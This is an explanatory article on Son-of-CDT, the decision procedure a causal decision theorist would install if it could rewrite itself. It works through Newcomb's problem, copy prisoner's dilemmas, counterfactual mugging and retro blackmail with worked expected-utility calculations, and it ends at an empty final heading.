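# Son-of-CDT: what a causal decision theorist would rewrite itself into

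## Causal decision theory and correlations without causation

Son-of-CDT is the decision procedure that an agent following causal decision theory would install in itself if it could choose any procedure. An agent here is anything that chooses, whether a person or a program. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, using probabilities conditional on the act. The two rules pick the same act in most choices, but they differ when somebody has predicted the agent's choice or when a copy of the agent faces the same choice somewhere else. Such cases also give a CDT agent its reason for wanting a different procedure.

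### Expected utility and the causal counterfactual

Followers of either rule maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The probabilities have to depend on the act. For example, a student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* doesn't study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He forgets that studying raises his chance of passing.

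That leaves open what "if" means in the formula, and here the two rules differ:

EDT: choose the act a that maximises Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

CDT: choose the act a that maximises Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

P(o | a) is ordinary conditional probability, the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a. It measures how strongly the act indicates the outcome. An act can indicate an outcome without influencing it. Similarly, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads on the next toss becomes more likely, although the first toss does not affect the second. P(o | do(a)), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the probability of o if an outside intervention set the act to a. Placing the coin heads-up by hand would not change the probability of heads on the next toss. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed a causal reading of "if" in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard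 and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. Several versions of CDT now exist, and they agree in ordinary cases.

The imagined world in the CDT formula is a causal counterfactual. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online primer, shows how to construct one using the Kennedy assassination. The method is to keep the world as it was until Lee Harvey Oswald decides to shoot, change only that decision, and then run events forward to see whether somebody else shoots Kennedy. Probably nobody does, even though anyone who learned that Oswald did not in fact shoot Kennedy would conclude that somebody else did.

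A causal model makes the recipe exact. The model has a variable for each relevant fact, an equation that determines each variable from its causes, and a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Sjölander (2026) explains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that one intervenes on an act by deleting its equation and writing the chosen value into every other equation where the act appears. On the graph, this removes the arrows into the act and keeps the arrows out of it, so the intervention can change the act's effects but not its causes.

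The smoking lesion is a standard example of the cut's effect. In an imaginary world, a lesion makes people fond of smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it get cancer, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. A CDT agent that sets its act to "smoke" cuts the arrow from lesion to smoking, so the probability of the lesion doesn't change, and smoking is worth $1,000 more than abstaining. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be strong evidence that it has the lesion. Most writers think the CDT agent is right to smoke, though some defenders of EDT argue that an EDT agent with enough self-knowledge would smoke too.

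### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that made the difference between the rules famous, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already examined the agent. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing, and nothing the agent does now can change the contents.

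| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Take the CDT calculation first. The agent's disposition before the examination is a cause of its act and also of the prediction. The intervention cuts the act off from that disposition, so the probability that the opaque box is full has the same value, p, whichever act the agent considers:

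One box: p × 1,000,000

Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The second line is larger by $1,000 for every value of p, so a CDT agent takes both boxes whether it is convinced that the box is full or that it is empty. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, p will be low in practice, because an agent that can follow this argument knows that it will two-box and that a good predictor will have predicted this. It still takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000.

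An EDT agent uses the predictor's accuracy instead. Call it R, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two:

One box: R × 1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

With R at 99%, the conditional expectation is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the EDT agent takes one box. It would do the same whenever R exceeds 0.5005. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) gives this threshold alongside the CDT calculation, which favours two boxes at any accuracy. Neal defends two-boxing but acknowledges that 57 years of argument have produced no consensus.

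### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The same conflict can arise without a predictor. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers this game with two identical deterministic agents who each know that the other is identical. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the copy's.

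| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither agent's act causes the other's, so a CDT agent assigns a fixed probability p to the copy's cooperating. Its expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 for defecting, so it defects whatever p is. The copy runs the same calculation and defects too, and each receives 1. The calculation includes the payoffs of 3 and 0, which are impossible in this game because two identical deterministic agents in identical positions cannot act differently. An EDT agent conditions on its own act, so it gives those payoffs no weight. It expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates.

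With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma has exactly the structure of Newcomb's problem. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one per prisoner. Defecting always adds 1 to the agent's own payoff, just as the transparent box always adds $1,000. The other player's cooperation adds 2, just as the full opaque box adds $1,000,000. The other player's choice serves as the prediction, because one way to predict someone is to put a replica of him in the same situation and watch what it does.

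Lewis also gave a general threshold for when the two rules conflict. EDT and CDT disagree whenever the agent thinks the prediction, or the replica, will match its choice with a probability above (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the sure gain to the uncertain one. In Newcomb's problem r is 0.001, so the threshold is again 0.5005. In the dilemma above r is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.75. An EDT agent whose partner matches its choice 90% of the time expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. Lewis sided with CDT and would have defected however certain he was that the two players would decide alike.

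### Non-causal correlation

In both problems the agent's choice matches something it does not cause, which is a non-causal correlation. In Newcomb's problem the choice matches an earlier prediction, and in the dilemma it matches a copy's choice. Lewis noted that the prediction could also come at the same time as the choice, or even afterwards, as long as the agent has no effect on it.

A fact correlates non-causally with an act when the fact's probability given the act differs from its probability under an intervention that sets the act. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) call problems "Newcomblike" when an act gives evidence about the world beyond its causal effect. If every correlation between the act and the rest of the world is due to the act's effects, the EDT and CDT formulas give the same numbers.

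The thresholds above are low enough for ordinary methods to reach, so these problems don't require a perfect predictor or an atom-for-atom duplicate. Neal describes a predictor who sorts people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and looks up how members of each category have usually chosen. Groups differ on average in almost everything, so they very probably differ in how often they one-box. An artificial agent is easier to predict than a person, and Soares and Fallenstein imagine one whose programmers know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

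The correlation must still hold given what the agent already knows. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a game-show oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can infer before deciding that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives no further evidence about the box, and an EDT agent in her place would also take both boxes. A predictor's record over many people therefore does not settle whether a particular agent faces a non-causal correlation.

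Neal argues that a predictor who is almost never wrong would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. He adds that, on a functionalist view of consciousness, which ties experience to the processes a system runs and not to its material, the agent could not tell whether it was the original or the simulation. Its choice might then cause the box to be full, so Neal concludes that CDT favours taking one box. One can fairly object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem. For an agent certain that it faces the real boxes, two-boxing again yields $1,000 more.

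### Logical decision theory

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if it set the output of its decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. The family includes functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. An agent following it evaluates its options by intervening on a variable in a graph, as a CDT agent does, but the variable is the algorithm's output, which has arrows to the agent's own act and to any prediction or copy. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so it cooperates. EDT recommends the same choices in these two cases, but the LDT agent differs from EDT in the lesion case, where it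 smokes because a lesion does not run or predict anyone's algorithm. A deterministic algorithm has only one possible output on a given input, so supposing a different output means reasoning from a mathematical falsehood, and none of these works gives a complete account of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct graph of the logical dependencies, and they call deriving one from evidence perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The Arbital primer's formula for LDT also relies on a logical counterfactual, for which its contributors say they have no general algorithm.

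### Self-modification

A CDT agent can want to change how it decides without accepting LDT. An agent self-modifies when it replaces its own decision procedure or builds a successor that decides in its place. The plainest case is a program that rewrites its own source code. A program that writes a second program, hands over its resources and shuts down also self-modifies, because in both cases an act now determines which procedure will make the later choices. Ordinary precommitment is narrower. An agent that pays an assistant to threaten it with a gun if it reaches for the second box has changed the consequences of one choice but still decides in the same way.

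CDT evaluates the choice of a decision procedure the same way it evaluates the choice of a box in Newcomb's problem. The agent treats installing the procedure as an act independent of its causes and works out the act's effects. These include the decisions the new procedure will make and the reactions of anyone who examines it, such as a predictor who fills her boxes according to what she finds.

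## What a causal decision theorist would rewrite itself into

### The gain from changing before the copy exists

Suppose a CDT agent learns that somebody is about to copy it and that it will then play the prisoner's dilemma once against the copy, for the payoffs given earlier. Soares and Fallenstein compare two options the agent has before the copying. If it stays as it is, the copy will also follow CDT, both will defect, and the agent will get 1. If it replaces its decision procedure with one that simply cooperates, the copy will have that procedure too, both will cooperate, and the agent will get 2. Because the copying comes after the rewrite, the rewrite causes the copy to cooperate, and a CDT agent takes that effect into account. It therefore rewrites itself, without accepting that one player's choice in the dilemma controls the other's.

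The figure of 2 depends on the players being identical, so that no program can tell the original from the copy. If a program could tell them apart, an agent that cared only about the original's payoff would install one that defects in the original and cooperates in the copy, and would get 3.

Newcomb's problem gives the same incentive until the predictor examines the agent. If she is always right, an agent that makes itself a one-boxer beforehand gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anybody who can commit to one-boxing at this stage should do so, and two-boxers can agree. He means a binding commitment, so the later self just carries out the plan and has no decision to make.

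*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes a CDT agent that would refuse to rewrite itself, but only because it values thinking in the CDT way for its own sake, so highly that no prize could make up for abandoning it. The derivation below is for agents that value a decision procedure only for the outcomes it produces.

### Why the preference reverses

The agent has to rewrite itself before it is copied. Soares and Fallenstein divide the scenario into four moments. At t = 1 the agent may rewrite itself, at t = 2 somebody copies it, at t = 3 the agent and its copy may each rewrite themselves, and at t = 4 they play. Suppose the agent doesn't rewrite itself at t = 1. At t = 3 it again considers becoming a cooperator, but the copy now exists, and changing its own code won't change the copy's. Once again, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the copy does, so neither rewrites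 itself, both defect, and each gets 1.

Between t = 1 and t = 3, the agent's utilities stay the same and it learns nothing unexpected. Only the causal counterfactual changes. A change imagined at t = 1 affects both players, while one imagined at t = 3 affects only one of them. Soares and Fallenstein call an agent's preferences together with its way of constructing counterfactuals its "optimization target", and they describe CDT's target as drifting over time. They accept that the later calculation would be right for programmers who could edit one player after the copying without changing the other, and that these programmers should make that player defect. A CDT agent at t = 3 reasons as if it were in their position, although an identical agent is making the same choice about the other player.

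Because of the reversal, a CDT agent will pay to bind its later self, and the later self will pay to get free. Arbital illustrates this with the assistant who threatens to shoot the agent if it reaches for the second box. Before the predictor, Omega, arrives, the agent might pay $100 for the threat, or even $100,000, since the threat is worth $999,000 against a perfect predictor. If it later gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away for another $100, it will pay again, because taking the transparent box is by then worth $1,000 to it. It will do so even if it believes that Omega foresaw all this and left the opaque box empty, in which case it ends up with $800 after both $100 payments. A threat that the agent can pay to remove is a weak commitment. Rewriting its own code is a better one, because no CDT agent remains afterward who would want to undo the change.

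A defender of CDT can deny that any preference has really reversed. Yudkowsky illustrates this reply with a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen, in which Row moves first and Column second. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column holds back | Column grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column always gets 1 more by grabbing than by holding back. Row foresees this and plays safe, and both get 2. Column would give up 0.2 to bind itself to holding back if Row knew about it, because Row would then trust and Column would end up with 2.8. Column's preferences among the four outcomes never change, and it gives up the 0.2 to influence Row. Likewise, a CDT agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 at every moment and binds itself only to influence the predictor.

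Yudkowsky doesn't accept this for Newcomb's problem. People who decide on the spot to take one box do just as well as people who resolved to do so in advance, so he thinks the agent is giving something up for a benefit that a different way of deciding would have provided without the sacrifice. But the derivation only requires that an agent looking ahead to Newcomb's problem would prefer another procedure, and that is true even if the defender of CDT is right about preferences.

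A decision theory is reflectively stable if its followers would keep it when given the choice. CDT is not reflectively stable for agents that expect to face Newcomblike problems. Before Soares and Fallenstein, philosophers had already discussed CDT agents' willingness to pay for precommitment and CDT's failure to recommend itself. Soares and Fallenstein cite Burgess (2004) on the first point and take the term "not self-recommending" from Skyrms (1982) and Meacham (2010).

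### Deriving the successor

A procedure that always cooperates suits one game against one opponent, but it would get nothing against a stranger who defects. Yudkowsky considers a less crude patch, in which the agent follows CDT except that it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent that expected to face that problem would prefer the patched procedure to its present one. But Yudkowsky does not claim that the agent would adopt the patch, since it might prefer a third procedure to both. He adds that he has never seen a formal framework for comparing the expected utilities of whole decision algorithms.

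For the CDT agent's own choice, the CDT formula already supplies most of what such a framework needs. The agent puts "install this code at time t" in the place of the act. What the code is worth to the agent depends on what it would do in each situation, so the agent is in effect choosing among policies. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define it as a function from the history so far, meaning everything the agent has done and perceived, to the next act. For each policy π the agent works out

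EU_t(π) = Σ P_t(o | do(code at t = π)) × U(o)

and installs the policy π* that gives the highest value. From then on, whenever the history is h, the successor performs the act π*(h).

P_t stands for the agent's credences (degrees of belief) at t. The do-operator cuts the arrows into the new code, so the agent holds fixed its original code, every scan or copy already made of it, and whatever the people who made them infer from it. The operator leaves intact the arrows from the new code to the agent's later acts and to anyone who afterwards reads the code, copies it or watches it run.

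In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor who examines the agent after t, a policy of taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and a policy of taking both is worth $1,000. If the predictor examined the agent before t, the new code cannot affect the opaque box, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. A policy can assign different acts to different observations, so an agent that will know which kind of predictor it faces installs code that takes one box if the predictor examined the agent after t and both boxes if the examination came before t.

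Soares and Fallenstein give the same definition in words. At every time after t, the successor does whatever would have been best according to the causal counterfactual constructed at t. They note that it would score highly on all Newcomblike problems that begin after t but would keep doing badly on those that began earlier.

In principle, the agent can install a program that stores its utilities, its credences at t and a record of the installation, and that works out the best act for each history as it comes up. The agent therefore does not need a list of the problems it will face and, as Arbital remarks, the program needs no special clause for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

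Planners in sequential problems usually meet a different requirement, time consistency. Everitt and colleagues define a policy as time consistent if, after every possible history, the act it assigns is the best one by the agent's estimate at that point. Such planners predict what their later selves will want and plan around it. Son-of-CDT's acts only have to be best as judged at t, and some of them would look like mistakes to a CDT agent in the successor's place.

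Treating a choice of code as a choice of policy assumes that nobody cares how the code reaches its decisions. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor who puts a million in a box only for agents that choose their box by alphabetical order. A CDT agent that expected to meet this predictor would install code that chooses alphabetically on that occasion and calculates consequences on all others. In Newcomb's problem and the dilemma, the payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do, so two programs with the same policy are worth the same. Even there, some writers doubt that the formula always picks out a single successor.

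### Causal descent and clock time

Arbital gives the example of a program that starts out with CDT and gains the ability to rewrite its own source code at 7am. The primer describes what the program would install as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am". If a predictor learns about the successor from the new code, the successor takes one box, as an LDT agent would. It cooperates with a selfish clone made after 7am and defects against one made before.

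The successor's choice depends on whether the agent's rewrite causally affects Omega's prediction, not on the time of the prediction. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at 7am and Omega makes its prediction at 9am. If Omega works from a scan of the agent's brain taken at 6am, the rewrite does not affect the prediction, and the successor takes both boxes. If Omega works from an 8am scan, the rewrite does affect the prediction, and the successor takes one. The primer itself gives both cases, so its phrase "formed after 7am" is evidently shorthand.

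Arbital's *Son of CDT* states the condition more accurately. The successor acts as if it controls things that correlate with its choices and are causally downstream of its creation. A downstream correlation exists because someone copied, read or observed the new procedure, so installing the procedure causes it. An upstream correlation comes instead from the agent's original code, or from mere similarity between agents that never had contact.

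The table applies this test to a choice of boxes at 10am. The backup case, which is not one of Arbital's, shows that the time of the scan can also be misleading.

| What Omega examined | When it predicted | Is the rewrite a cause of the prediction? | Successor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, at 6am | 6.30am | No | Both boxes |
| The agent, at 6am | 9am | No | Both boxes |
| A 6am backup of the agent, at 8am | 9am | No | Both boxes |
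| The agent, at 8am | 9am | Yes | One box |

Omega can work out from the 6am scan of the original code that the agent will rewrite itself and what the new code will be. As Arbital stresses, Omega expects the agent to arrive with the same algorithm whichever scan it used. With the 6am scan, however, it expects this algorithm to take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. The CDT agent wrote "take both boxes" for that case because, at 7am, it took Omega's existing scan as given and saw that doing so would gain it $1,000. The same reasoning exposes the successor to retro blackmail, in which the blackmailer works from the agent's original code.

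If the clones are made at 6am and each gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am, both install the same procedure and so remain as alike as before. But neither clone's rewrite causes the other's, so both successors defect, and each gets 1 when mutual cooperation would have given it 2.

### When the successor cannot tell

In practice an agent may have no idea what a predictor has read. Suppose it expects to meet Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor who will have read the new code with probability p and will otherwise have worked from the old code. The successor will get no clue about which it was, so its policy has to assign the same act to both cases. Let q be the probability that a predictor who used the old code has filled the opaque box. At time t the agent calculates

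One box: p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × q × 1,000,000

Both boxes: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × (q × 1,000,000 + 1,000) = 1,000 + (1 − p) × q × 1,000,000

The terms with q are the same on both lines and cancel. One-boxing is better when p × 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, or when p is more than 0.001. So the successor leaves the transparent box behind if the chance that the predictor read the new code is more than one in a thousand.

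The threshold rises if the predictor makes mistakes. If she reads the new code correctly with probability R, the successor takes one box when p exceeds 0.001/(2R − 1). This threshold is about 0.00102 for a predictor who is right 99% of the time and 0.005 for one who is right 60%. When the agent is certain that she read the new code, p is 1 and the successor takes one box if R exceeds 0.5005, the same accuracy at which an EDT agent starts to take one box in the ordinary problem.

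A CDT agent may therefore pay for information that loses its successor money. Suppose p is 0.5 and the successor can't tell which code the predictor used. It takes one box whoever it faces, and a predictor with the old code can work that out, so she fills the opaque box too. The agent gets $1,000,000 either way. If the successor could find out which code the predictor used, it would take both boxes from a predictor who used the old code. She would foresee this and leave the opaque box empty, so it would get $1,000. Yet at time t the CDT agent would pay up to $500 for the successor to have this information, because it calculates that the knowledge adds $1,000 in half of the cases. In those cases the knowledge actually costs it $999,000.

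### Observations do not change the policy

Son-of-CDT responds to what it observes, since its policy assigns acts to observations. But it does not use its observations to reconsider which policy is best, because it always judges policies by the credences the CDT agent had at t.

A bet usually called counterfactual mugging shows what this involves. Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Suppose the toss comes after t and Omega makes a perfect prediction by reading the new code. At time t the agent compares two policies:

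Pay on tails: 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

Refuse on tails: 0

It installs the policy of paying. The coin then lands tails and Omega asks for the money. A CDT agent would refuse, because paying costs $100 and has no good effects. An EDT agent would refuse too, because it has seen the coin and paying would no longer be evidence that it will get the $10,000. The successor also knows the coin landed tails, but it pays because it follows the policy that was better at t, when heads was still possible.

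The policy the agent installs depends on c, its credence in heads at t. Paying is the better policy when 10,000 × c is more than 100 × (1 − c), or when c is above about 1%. An agent that already knew at t that the coin had landed tails would install a policy of refusing. If the coin had landed but the agent had not yet heard the result, c would still be 0.5 and it would install a policy of paying. Paying is the better policy only if Omega reads the new code. If Omega works from an old scan, the new policy has no effect on the $10,000, and the successor keeps its $100.

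Soares and Fallenstein give an example with higher stakes, the counterfactual blackmail problem. A researcher who can perfectly predict programs from their source code has obtained the code of a wealthy trading agent. The researcher has also written a computer virus that will cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each if it activates. Once the virus is deployed, the agent has a day to stop it by paying $100 million. The researcher will deploy it only if quite sure that the agent will pay. A CDT agent facing the deployed virus pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher predicts this and deploys the virus.

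If the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code, it will install a policy of refusing to pay. The researcher reads the new code, sees no prospect of payment and leaves the virus alone. If the virus is deployed anyway, perhaps through a blunder, the successor will still refuse and lose $150 million, when a CDT agent would have paid and lost only $100 million. But a policy of paying loses $100 million for certain, so a CDT agent at time t prefers the policy of refusing unless it thinks a researcher who foresaw the refusal would deploy the virus anyway with a probability above two thirds.

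Soares and Fallenstein call this way of deciding "policy selection" and theories that use it "updateless". They think it can only help, because an agent that selects policies can always choose to act as if it had updated on everything it has seen, but an agent that updates cannot always do the reverse.

Arbital gives a more everyday case, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is stranded in the desert, and a selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers it a lift into town in return for a promise to pay $1,000 on arrival. The agent values its life at $1,000,000. Once it is safely in town, neither CDT nor EDT gives it a reason to pay, and the driver can tell this from its face. If the agent had replaced CDT before the two met, its successor would pay. The new code would cause what the driver sees in the successor's face, so the rewrite would cause the lift.

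### Why later generations keep the same dividing moment

The successor may rewrite itself again or build other agents. Suppose it was installed at 7am and considers handing over to a new program at noon. It makes this choice using its policy rather than CDT, and the policy assigns the act that is best as judged at 7am. By that standard, one-boxing for a predictor who scanned the successor at 10am is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so the new program must take one box from her. It must also take both boxes from a predictor who has only a 6am scan, as the successor would have done. A CDT agent choosing at noon would instead move the dividing moment to noon, and its new program would take both boxes even from a predictor who scanned the agent at 10am.

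All later generations inherit what Arbital calls the "magic moment", the time when the original CDT agent first wrote code. Each of them cares whether Omega's knowledge of it is causally downstream of that moment. Every policy a descendant could follow was already available to the CDT agent at 7am, and it chose the best one. The successor is therefore reflectively stable, meaning that it cannot improve on itself by its own standard, unless somebody rewards particular code, as the predictor who favours alphabetizers does.

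A CDT agent has no such fixed moment until it makes the change, and waiting can cost it money. If it changes at 8am instead of 7am, a 7.30am scan is upstream of the change rather than downstream. Its successor will then take both boxes from the predictor who made the scan, and get $999,000 less than if the agent had changed at 7am. A CDT agent that expects anyone to examine it soon should therefore rewrite itself at the first opportunity.

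### How the idea got its name

Yudkowsky claimed in a 2010 paper that a causal or evidential agent that could modify itself would choose to imitate a "timeless" agent on a large class of problems. Timeless decision theory, which he proposed in the same paper, is an early member of the LDT family. His argument uses two invented agents, Gloria and Reena. Gloria always makes the decision that gives the best results for agents disposed to make it. Reena follows CDT but can bind herself with resolutions. Because she doesn't know which Newcomblike problem she will face, she resolves to do what Gloria would do in any problem where the outcome depends on the sort of decision she makes. Yudkowsky concludes that Reena turns herself entirely into Gloria.

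That conclusion is too strong. Gloria takes one box even if the predictor made her prediction long before Reena made any resolution. Reena would want her resolution to exclude such cases, because by her reckoning one-boxing in them gives up $1,000. The reasoning that Yudkowsky gives her is about future predictions, and it works for those. With this exception, Reena becomes Son-of-CDT, the kind of third procedure that Yudkowsky left room for when he declined to say that a CDT agent would install the simple patch.

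According to Arbital, logical decision theorists use "Son-of-CDT" for the algorithm into which a CDT agent modifies itself, and also for a separate program that a CDT agent writes to decide in its place. People in online discussions also called the successor "CDT++", meaning a procedure that treats whatever it influences after the change as timeless decision theory would and everything earlier as CDT would. Soares and Fallenstein defined the successor in 2014 by the counterfactual constructed at time t, but they didn't name it.

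## Why predictors and copies from before the change are left out

Son-of-CDT takes both boxes when the predictor worked from the agent's original code, and it usually gets only $1,000. The CDT agent that installed it could foresee this and could have installed any other procedure, including one that takes a single box from every predictor. It still chose son-of-CDT because it used CDT to make the choice.

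### The argument in four premises

1. Installing a decision procedure is an act, just as taking a box is.
2. A CDT agent judges an act by its effects and holds everything else fixed.
3. The rewrite has no effect on a prediction that somebody derives from the original code, or on a copy that somebody made before the rewrite.
4. With the prediction or the copy's choice fixed, a procedure that respects the correlation does no better than one that ignores it, and in the standard problems it does worse.

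The agent therefore sees no gain in a procedure that respects upstream correlations. To put this in symbols, let x be an upstream fact, such as whether the opaque box is full. The new code doesn't affect x, so P_t(x | do(code at t = π)) is simply P_t(x). In a problem where the successor makes a single observation h, the value of a policy π is

EU_t(π) = Σ P_t(x) × U(π(h), x)

The policy changes the utilities in this sum but not the probabilities. The best policy therefore assigns the act that a CDT agent with the same credences would choose when facing the problem, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself for it.

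The argument works even if the agent is certain that the predictor foresees both the rewrite and the later choice of boxes. The agent then thinks the opaque box is almost certainly empty, whichever code it considers installing.

### Twins copied before either can rewrite

Soares and Fallenstein consider a case where the two players can rewrite themselves only after the copying. If neither twin can examine the other's new code, choosing a program is just like choosing an act. If the other twin installs cooperation with probability q, installing cooperation is worth 2q and installing defection is worth 2q + 1. Each twin therefore installs defection or keeps CDT, which also defects here. The twins can know that they will make the same change, but each holds the other's change fixed while comparing its own options.

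The twins also have no reason to install a more sophisticated program. Suppose each will install either defection or a full LDT program, and let q now be the probability that the other installs LDT. An LDT program has an expected payoff of 2q if it cooperates, since only another LDT program will cooperate with it, and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates when q is above 0.5. In that range, installing LDT is worth 2q and installing defection is worth 2q + 1, so a CDT agent has a reason to avoid LDT. When q is below 0.5, the LDT program defects and the two options are worth the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

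The result depends on how the change spreads as well as on when the copying happened. Suppose one twin can issue a command that overwrites both programs with a cooperating one. The command affects the other twin, so a CDT agent that otherwise expects mutual defection would give up as much as 1 unit of payoff to issue it. Two separate rewrites could produce the same pair of programs, but the agent would expect its own rewrite to lower its payoff by 1, because that rewrite wouldn't affect the other twin. If the twins can read each other's new code, however, one twin's rewrite can affect what the other does.

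### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein apply the same reasoning to a threat, which they call the retro blackmail problem. The virus, the $150 million loss if it activates and the $100 million demand are the same as in counterfactual blackmail, and the researcher again deploys the virus only when confident that the agent will pay. But the agent can now rewrite itself after the researcher has taken its original source code and before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. The researcher knows that the agent will have this chance and must predict how the agent will use it.

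The agent considers a patch that would make it refuse every such demand. Let d be the probability that the researcher deploys the virus. The researcher works from the original code, so the agent uses the same d whether or not it installs the patch. Its expected losses, in millions of dollars, are

With the patch: 150 × d

Without the patch: 100 × d

The patch adds 50d to the expected loss, so the agent rejects it for any d above zero. The researcher can predict from the original code that the agent will reject the patch and pay, so the researcher deploys the virus and collects $100 million. If the original program had been one that installs the patch, the researcher could have predicted that too and would not have deployed the virus.

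In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein add that the agent might pay $49 million to avoid the patch. The amount it would pay depends on how likely it thinks the instance of itself in the researcher's reasoning is to avoid the patch too. If the agent is certain of this, d is 1 and it expects the patch to add $50 million to its losses, so it would pay $49 million to avoid it. It then also pays the researcher and loses $149 million in total. If d were 0.5, it would pay up to $25 million to avoid the patch.

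An agent that started out with CDT would reject the patch even before the researcher had obtained its original code, because no later rewrite can change what that code was. Anyone who obtains it can therefore put the agent in a Newcomblike problem that began in its past. The agent would, however, pay up to 100d million dollars to destroy every surviving copy of the original code, since the researcher could then read only the new code. It would thus pay both to keep its original code from the researcher and to avoid the patch, even though the researcher could do nothing with the code of an agent that accepts such patches.

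Choosing a whole policy instead of a single act doesn't solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an updateless variant of CDT still pays in retro blackmail, because its choice of policy doesn't affect what the researcher concludes from the old code. They infer that a satisfactory theory needs a different kind of counterfactual as well as policy selection.

### The reasoning that would accept the patch

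Soares and Fallenstein write out two trains of thought for an agent that expects retro blackmail in the future. In the CDT version, the agent reasons that the instance in the researcher's prediction chooses independently of it. If that instance accepts the patch, there will be no blackmail whatever the agent does. If that instance rejects it, the blackmail will come anyway, and the agent had better be able to pay. The agent concludes that the patch does no good in either case.

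An agent following the other version reasons that the instance is the same program considering the same patch, so the two will reach the same conclusion. If the agent accepts the patch, the instance accepts it too and the researcher keeps the virus back. If the agent rejects it, the instance also rejects it and the researcher attacks. The probability of deployment is now 0 on one line and 1 on the other:

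With the patch: 150 × 0 = 0

Without the patch: 100 × 1 = 100

The two reasoners can agree about all the facts, including that the instance will decide as they do, and still disagree about what would have happened if they had decided otherwise. A CDT agent that rejects the patch thinks that if it had accepted, the instance would still have rejected, and the agent would have lost $150 million. An LDT agent thinks the instance would have accepted too, and the loss would have been zero. No experiment can settle this, because a deterministic program that rejects the patch rejects it on every run. The LDT agent's argument also relies on a logical counterfactual, for which Soares and Fallenstein have no complete formal account.

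The argument for accepting the patch does not require a perfect predictor. If the researcher correctly predicts the agent's response to the patch with probability R, the expected loss is $150 million × (1 − R) with the patch and $100 million × R without it, so the patch is better when R is above 0.6. At 90% accuracy, the losses are $15 million and $90 million. The researcher's accuracy does not affect the CDT comparison, because the same d appears on both lines whatever its value.

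### If the agent might be the predictor's simulation

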